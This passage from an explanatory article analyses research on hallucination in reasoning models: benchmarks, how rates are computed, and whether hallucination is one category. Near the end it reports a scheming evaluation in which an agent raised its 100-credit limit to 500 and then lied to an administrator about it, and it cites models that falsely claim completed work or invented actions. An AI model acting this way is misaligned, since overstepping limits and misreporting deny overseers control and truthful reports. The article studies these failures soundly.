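Hallucination rates varied widely among reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B hallucinated on 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size. But MiniMax-M3, another reasoning model, had the lowest rate of all, at 23%.

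An invented package name is also a security risk, because an attacker can publish malicious code under that name and wait for someone to install it. The study recommends checking names against the official package lists while the model writes code. This would catch most invented packages, but it would miss the 18% of hallucinations about nonexistent packages and features in which the code was real and only its description was false.

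## Why studies reach conflicting conclusions

Studies disagree on whether reasoning increases or reduces hallucination. *PhantomBench* (2026), which uses questions about terms and entities that don't exist, found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in ordinary ones. On another test, HalluHard, reasoning lowered the rate, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

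PhantomBench and HalluHard test different behavior. A model passes PhantomBench by declining to define terms that don't exist. HalluHard has 950 questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-ups, and tests whether the sources a model cites exist and support its claims. Extra thinking could help a model match its claims to its sources without making it more likely to say that a term is made up.

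### One pair of models, opposite results

Several research groups have compared DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model, with DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model from the same family.

| What the researchers measured | V3 | R1 | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" (Kalai and colleagues) | Repeatedly wrong | Right | R1 |
| Correct answers on SimpleQA (Yao and colleagues) | 23.8% | 28.5% | R1 |
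| Correct answers on TriviaQA (Yao and colleagues) | 76.8% | 79.0% | R1 |
| Refusals of unanswerable problems (Liang and colleagues) | 58.4% | 52.2% | V3 |
| Hallucinations when told to use a missing tool (Yin and colleagues) | 10.8% | 17.6% | V3 |

R1 did better when the problem had a right answer, while V3 did better when the model should have said that the problem had no answer or that the tool was missing. This fits AbstentionBench's finding that other reasoning models abstained less often.

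R1 got the letter count right by spelling out the word, but this method can't supply facts the model never learned, such as a stranger's birthday. The example is therefore good evidence that reasoning can prevent counting errors, but it doesn't show whether reasoning prevents errors about unlearned facts.

The studies may not have used identical versions of the two models, and V3 and R1 differ in more than whether they reason. The table can't show which part of R1's training caused the difference.

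### Counting right answers instead of wrong ones

Yao and colleagues began with two reports that seemed to conflict, DeepSeek's that R1 did better on SimpleQA and OpenAI's that o3 hallucinated more than o1. The two companies used different measures. DeepSeek counted correct answers, while OpenAI's hallucination rate counted wrong ones. o3 also improved on DeepSeek's measure, because it gave more right answers than o1 as well as more wrong ones. The baselines differed too, since DeepSeek compared R1 with a non-reasoning model and OpenAI compared o3 with an earlier reasoning model.

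Yao and colleagues then tested reasoning models trained in three ways. In the first, the model imitates worked examples of reasoning and then undergoes reinforcement learning. The other two each use only one of those stages. The table gives some of the changes in accuracy relative to a non-reasoning version.

| Training | Model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
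| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Imitation only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |

All four models that went through both stages improved on both tests, while every model that went through only one stage lost accuracy on at least one test. Yao and colleagues conclude that training with both stages generally reduces hallucination and that training with only one increases it.

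These scores count only right answers, so a lower score could mean more false statements, more abstentions or more responses that never reached an answer. Yao and colleagues found that models trained only by reinforcement learning tended to repeat themselves in loops, which may account for some of MiMo's 30-point drop. A higher score doesn't prove that a model makes fewer false statements either, as o3's results show.

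The baselines may also have contributed to the split. Three of the four fully trained models were compared with versions already tuned to follow instructions, while the imitation-only models were compared with base models.

Even so, the reward alone does not easily explain the result, because both the group that improved and the group that did worst were trained partly through reinforcement learning with checkable answers. What the model learned before that stage also seems to matter.

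Later papers don't always preserve the split. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites Yao and colleagues and Li and Ng as "consistently finding" higher hallucination rates in reasoning models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) is more careful and reports that full training can reduce hallucination. *PhantomBench* cites Yao and colleagues, AbstentionBench, and Li and Ng as earlier evidence that reasoning models are more prone to hallucination. A reader counting those citations would think three studies had agreed on one finding, although AbstentionBench measured abstention and Yao and colleagues measured accuracy on trivia.

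### Two meanings of "more reasoning"

Researchers can compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one, or they can let a single model think for longer. In PhantomBench, the two comparisons gave opposite results. Reasoning models had higher hallucination rates than ordinary models, but GPT-OSS-20B had a lower rate at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. Part of that drop may be an artifact, because the model often ran past its token limit at the medium and high settings, and an unfinished response can't give a false definition.

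The wording of the question mattered too. Reasoning models were more likely than ordinary ones to abstain when asked whether a term or entity existed, but substantially more likely to fail when asked for a meaning, a date or a place. A study that used only the first kind of question would have found that reasoning helps.

Findings about perception conflict in a similar way. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compared eight reasoning models that can read images to the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from, and the reasoning models hallucinated more on all five tests. The paper attributes this to reasoning itself because the gap appeared at both 3 and 7 billion parameters. That makes model size an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from other effects of the extra training.

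Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, found that thinking reduced perceptual errors. They tested models on small simulated worlds, using a program that tracks each world's true state to mark answers automatically. Some of these worlds are gridworlds, which are simple maps with rooms, objects, fires and floods. With thinking turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate on perceptual questions about gridworlds fell from 2.8% to 1.1%. But the models read a written description or a map made of text characters, and a model can reread text line by line in its chain of thought. It may have no equally good way to look at an image again.

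### What a hallucination rate is a share of

The headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) says that, according to benchmarks, the new model is the least likely to hallucinate. The same answers can put either of two models ahead, depending on how hallucination is measured. The following numbers are invented.

| Result on the same 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
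|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 50 |
| Wrong | 15 | 20 |
| Abstained | 5 | 30 |
| Errors as a share of all questions | 15% | 20% |
| Errors as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75% | 40% |
| Errors as a share of questions attempted | 16% | 29% |

Model A gives fewer wrong answers, so users will see fewer falsehoods from it on questions like these. Model B is much more likely to abstain when it doesn't have the right answer. A developer checking whether a model can detect when it lacks the right answer would compare the 75% and 40%. The last row is more useful to someone who already has an answer and wants to know how far to trust it.

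The choice of denominator can also reverse the ranking of real models. In the SimpleQA figures from the *Nature* article, Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to 28% of all questions and Claude Opus 4.5 to 30%. Of the questions each model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer, Gemini gave wrong answers to 97% and Claude to 48%.

The AA-Omniscience test uses this second denominator, according to arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026). The post gives rates of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 28% for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and concludes that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much. But GPT-5.5's 86% amounts to about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions, as calculated earlier, and GLM-5.2 would give a third as many only if it answered the same number of questions correctly. If GLM-5.2 had answered 25 out of 100 correctly (an invented figure), it would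 have given 21 wrong answers, and GPT-5.5's 37 would be less than twice as many.

Developers can be unclear about the denominator of the rates they publish. In the o3 system card, OpenAI describes SimpleQA and PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. If the results were shares of attempts, the right and wrong answers would add up to 100%, but for o1 they add up to 91% on SimpleQA and 63% on PersonQA. The published figures therefore look like shares of all questions.

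Results also depend on whether researchers score individual claims or whole replies. In a later test about people, OpenAI counted a reply as a hallucination if any detail was wrong, so longer replies had more chances to fail. This affects comparisons of reasoning models because, in HalluHard, models that reasoned more wrote longer answers with more claims. A model can be more accurate per claim and still hallucinate in a larger share of its replies.

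### How the mix of failures changes the total

Two studies can test the same remedy, find the same effect on each type of failure and still report very different totals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new way of grading removes 60% of factual recall errors, 10% of fabricated steps, 20% of invented actions and 70% of answers to unanswerable problems.

| Failure | Share removed | Study 1: before | Study 1: removed | Study 2: before | Study 2: removed |
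|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall errors | 60% | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Fabricated steps | 10% | 40 | 4 | 80 | 8 |
| Invented actions | 20% | 30 | 6 | 80 | 16 |
| Answers to unanswerable problems | 70% | 50 | 35 | 20 | 14 |
| All four | | 200 | 93 (46.5%) | 200 | 50 (25%) |

The first team would report that grading explains nearly half of hallucination, and the second that it explains a quarter. Neither has made a mistake. If nᵢ is the number of errors of one kind, sᵢ is the share of them that the new grading removes, and N is the total number of errors, then

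total share removed = the sum over i of (nᵢ / N) × sᵢ.

The total is an average of the four effects, and the weights depend on which questions the researchers chose to ask.

A better remedy can even look worse. Suppose a third team tests a remedy that removes five percentage points more of every kind of error: 65%, 15%, 25% and 75%. If the team uses the same mix of errors as Study 2, the remedy will remove 60 of 200 errors and the team will report 30%, below the 46.5% from Study 1.

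In HalluWorld's gridworld results, the ranking of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-4o depends on how the question types are weighted. Pooled over all questions, Kimi's error rate was 9.3% and GPT-4o's was 12.6%. But Kimi's error rate was 47.4% on causal questions, which ask what will happen next, and below 10% on each of the other four types. If all five types counted equally, GPT-4o would do slightly better, with an error rate of 13.6% to Kimi's 13.9%. Liu, Gangal and colleagues cite Kimi's results as a reason to report each category separately.

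### When one reply fits two categories

Suppose the teacher asks a model to look up the ticket price with a "ticket checker" that nobody has installed. The request is impossible, and it gives the model an opportunity to invent an action.

| Reply | Answers an impossible request | Invents an action |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't have a ticket checker." | No | No |
| "A ticket costs 24 euros." | Yes | No |
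| "I ran the ticket checker, and a ticket costs 24 euros." | Yes | Yes |

The judge in *The Reasoning Trap* counts both the second and third replies as hallucinations, while a study of invented actions would count only the third. If a model gave the first reply 50 times in 100, the second 30 times and the third 20 times, *The Reasoning Trap* would report hallucinations in 50% of replies and the other study in 20%. Adding the two studies' counts would give 70 hallucinations, although only 50 replies went wrong, because the third reply would be counted twice.

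Remedies also affect the replies differently. Rewarding abstention could lead the model to give the first reply instead of either bad one. A grader that checked claims against the log would penalize only the third reply, and the model might learn to leave out the claim about the tool but still make up the price. In a study of invented actions, that would count as complete success.

Researchers who label each statement separately can avoid the double counting by also reporting how many replies contained at least one failure.

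Some overlaps are harder to see because they occur within a single test. OpenAI's test of facts about people mostly asks for details such as birth dates and spouses, but one question was "What impact have the allegations had on Asa Benveniste's career?" o3 replied that the allegations had had no impact because the poet died in 1990, and went on to treat them as real. OpenAI gives this as an example of a model accepting a false premise. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 corrected the premise, and the two Claude models declined to answer. A hallucination rate from this test therefore reflects how models handle false premises as well as how accurately they recall facts.

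### The case for one category

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, first published in December 2025, makes the most developed argument for treating these failures as one category. It defines hallucination as inaccurate world modeling that a user can observe in the output.

1. Specify a *reference world*, meaning whatever counts as true for the task, including its rules and the history of what has happened.
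2. Specify the *view*, the part of that world the model can see.
3. Specify a *conflict policy*, which settles which source wins when sources disagree.
4. Split the output into claims. If at least one is false in the reference world, the output contains a hallucination.

Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the passage takes priority over outside knowledge, but correct if outside knowledge takes priority. Two researchers can agree about what the model did and still disagree about whether it hallucinated, because they are using different conflict policies without stating them.

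Most of the teacher's exchange fits the definition. The date 1887 is false about the world, 17 × 4 = 58 is false in arithmetic, and "I opened the price list" is false about what happened in the session. The definition also helps explain why a remedy works for some hallucinations and not others. Document search changes the model's input, so it helps with facts that are in documents, but according to the paper, it barely helps when the truth depends on the state of a running program.

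The argument is stronger if the failures also share a cause. *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) suggests that hallucination is a symptom of reasoning about a problem without first defining it. Engineers describe a system before they analyze it, whereas language models tend to do both at once and leave the description implicit. The coach question supports this idea, since a model that had to list the journey's start and end before calculating would probably detect that the start was missing.

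A shared cause would justify a shared name even if the symptoms differed. Doctors use the name "tuberculosis" for infections of the lungs and of the spine because the same bacterium causes both, and the name would still be right if a drug worked better in one place than the other. So uneven results from remedies aren't enough to refute the case for one category.

Some training results also suggest a common influence. Song and colleagues found that training on ordinary maths problems made models refuse fewer unanswerable ones, and Yin and colleagues found that maths training increased tool hallucination. But the most likely common influence in these results is a tendency to answer, which a model can have even when its knowledge of the world is accurate.

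### Where the definition and the cause come apart

The unified definition doesn't clearly cover unanswerable problems. Under it, a claim can be true, false or unknown, and only false claims count as hallucinations. "The coach ride will take 50 minutes" is unknown rather than false. In one of its own examples, the paper gives the same label to a population that a model makes up for a fictional country. HalluWorld does count definite answers to unanswerable questions as hallucinations, because its answer key lists "can't determine" as correct. That rule is sensible, but it adds to the definition.

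A more serious problem is that *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* excludes some errors that its formal definition covers. The paper excludes "incentive or reward errors", in which a model may know that it is uncertain but answers confidently because of its training. The formal definition depends only on whether the claims are false, so a wrong guess at a birthday meets it whatever the model knew. Applying the exclusion would require finding out what was going on inside the model.

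Excluding errors caused by rewards from the definition of hallucination also settles the dispute over grading in advance, because no experiment could then show that rewards cause hallucinations. Without the exclusion, the question remains open, but "inaccurate world modeling" is then only a label for false claims and doesn't explain what causes them.

The paper's reply to Kalai and colleagues has a similar weakness. Its example is an agent that doesn't know a web page has a "Submit" button. A well-calibrated agent would say it was unsure how to continue, and the task would still fail. This is a fair point about usefulness, but by the paper's own account the agent has avoided a hallucination.

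### How evenly remedies work

If one faulty picture of the world caused all the failures, improving that picture should reduce them together. *HalluWorld*, by many of the same researchers, reports mixed results. The table compares the same model's rates with thinking turned off and on, as shares of the questions in each category.

| Model and setting | Perceptual errors | Causal errors |
|---|---|---|
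| Claude Sonnet 4.6, gridworld | 2.8% → 1.1% | 19.7% → 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, gridworld | 3.7% → 1.7% | 20.1% → 25.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, chess | 49.3% → 7.3% | 52.0% → 13.0% |

In gridworlds, thinking reduced errors about what the model sees but increased errors about what happens next. Liu, Gangal and colleagues suggest that a model can check what it sees by rereading the description, but that predicting what happens next gives it more chances to make up intermediate events. In chess, thinking greatly reduced both kinds of error for GPT-5.4-mini, but its memory errors fell only from 83.3% to 75.0%.

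The third setting uses recorded sessions of an agent typing commands into a computer. For GPT-5.5, adding thinking raised overall accuracy from 86.4% to about 95%. But at three of the four thinking levels, the model was worse at recognizing questions the record couldn't answer than it was without thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved in every category, so thinking doesn't always interfere with abstention.

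Error rates can differ between settings even within a single category. GPT-5.5 wrongly gave a definite answer to 0.1% of the uncertainty questions in gridworlds and to 23.1% of those about the command sessions.

HalluWorld concludes that different hallucinations probably come from "qualitatively distinct failure modes", but still describes all of them as failures of world modeling. It therefore defends both a single definition and several categories. The evidence against a shared cause is suggestive but not decisive, because thinking may do more than change a model's picture of the world. The benchmark also barely tests two of the four failures. It has few questions about facts learned in training, and its command sessions come from a different agent, so they test how well a model reads a log, not whether it reports its own actions honestly.

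Web search also has uneven effects. On HalluHard's research questions, it cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7% and its rate of claims unsupported by the source from 83.9% to 29.5%. The Decoder writes that the second rate fell much less, which is true in relative terms (65% versus 82%), but it fell more in percentage points (54 versus 32).

Using the name "hallucination" for several categories can be harmless as long as researchers report each category separately. A single pooled rate is harder to defend, because developers can't tell from it whether thinking, search or a change in grading will help.

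### How system cards divide their measurements

Developers separate many of these failures in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models, though often under headings that don't mention hallucination. The hallucination section of the o3 and o4-mini card covers only SimpleQA and PersonQA. The card includes a false report about an action among the scheming tests run by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. An agent limited to 100 computing credits raised the limit to 500, then falsely told an administrator who asked about it that it had stayed within the original limit. By the definitions used here, this is an invented action, but it had no effect on OpenAI's published hallucination rates.

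Anthropic groups its hallucination tests under honesty. The honesty chapter in one of its earlier cards has two parts, one on factual questions and one on false premises. The card for Claude Mythos Preview covers more, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of it. The card gives separate results for false premises, for whether pressure can make the model assert things it believes to be false, and for *input hallucinations*, in which the model claims to have tools it was not given or invents the content of missing inputs.

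Mythos Preview handled false premises honestly 80.0% of the time and resisted pressure 95.4% of the time. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't show which problem is worse, but averaging the scores to 87.7% would hide both results. Anthropic also made the false-premise test harder for this system card, so its scores aren't comparable with those in earlier cards. A lower score could reflect the harder test rather than a decline in honesty.

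OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points about the model's safety, including its cyber abilities, resistance to misuse and alignment, but none is about factual errors. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the card's alignment results show that Astra falsely claimed to have completed work much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader who searched the card only for "hallucination" could miss this direct evidence about invented actions.
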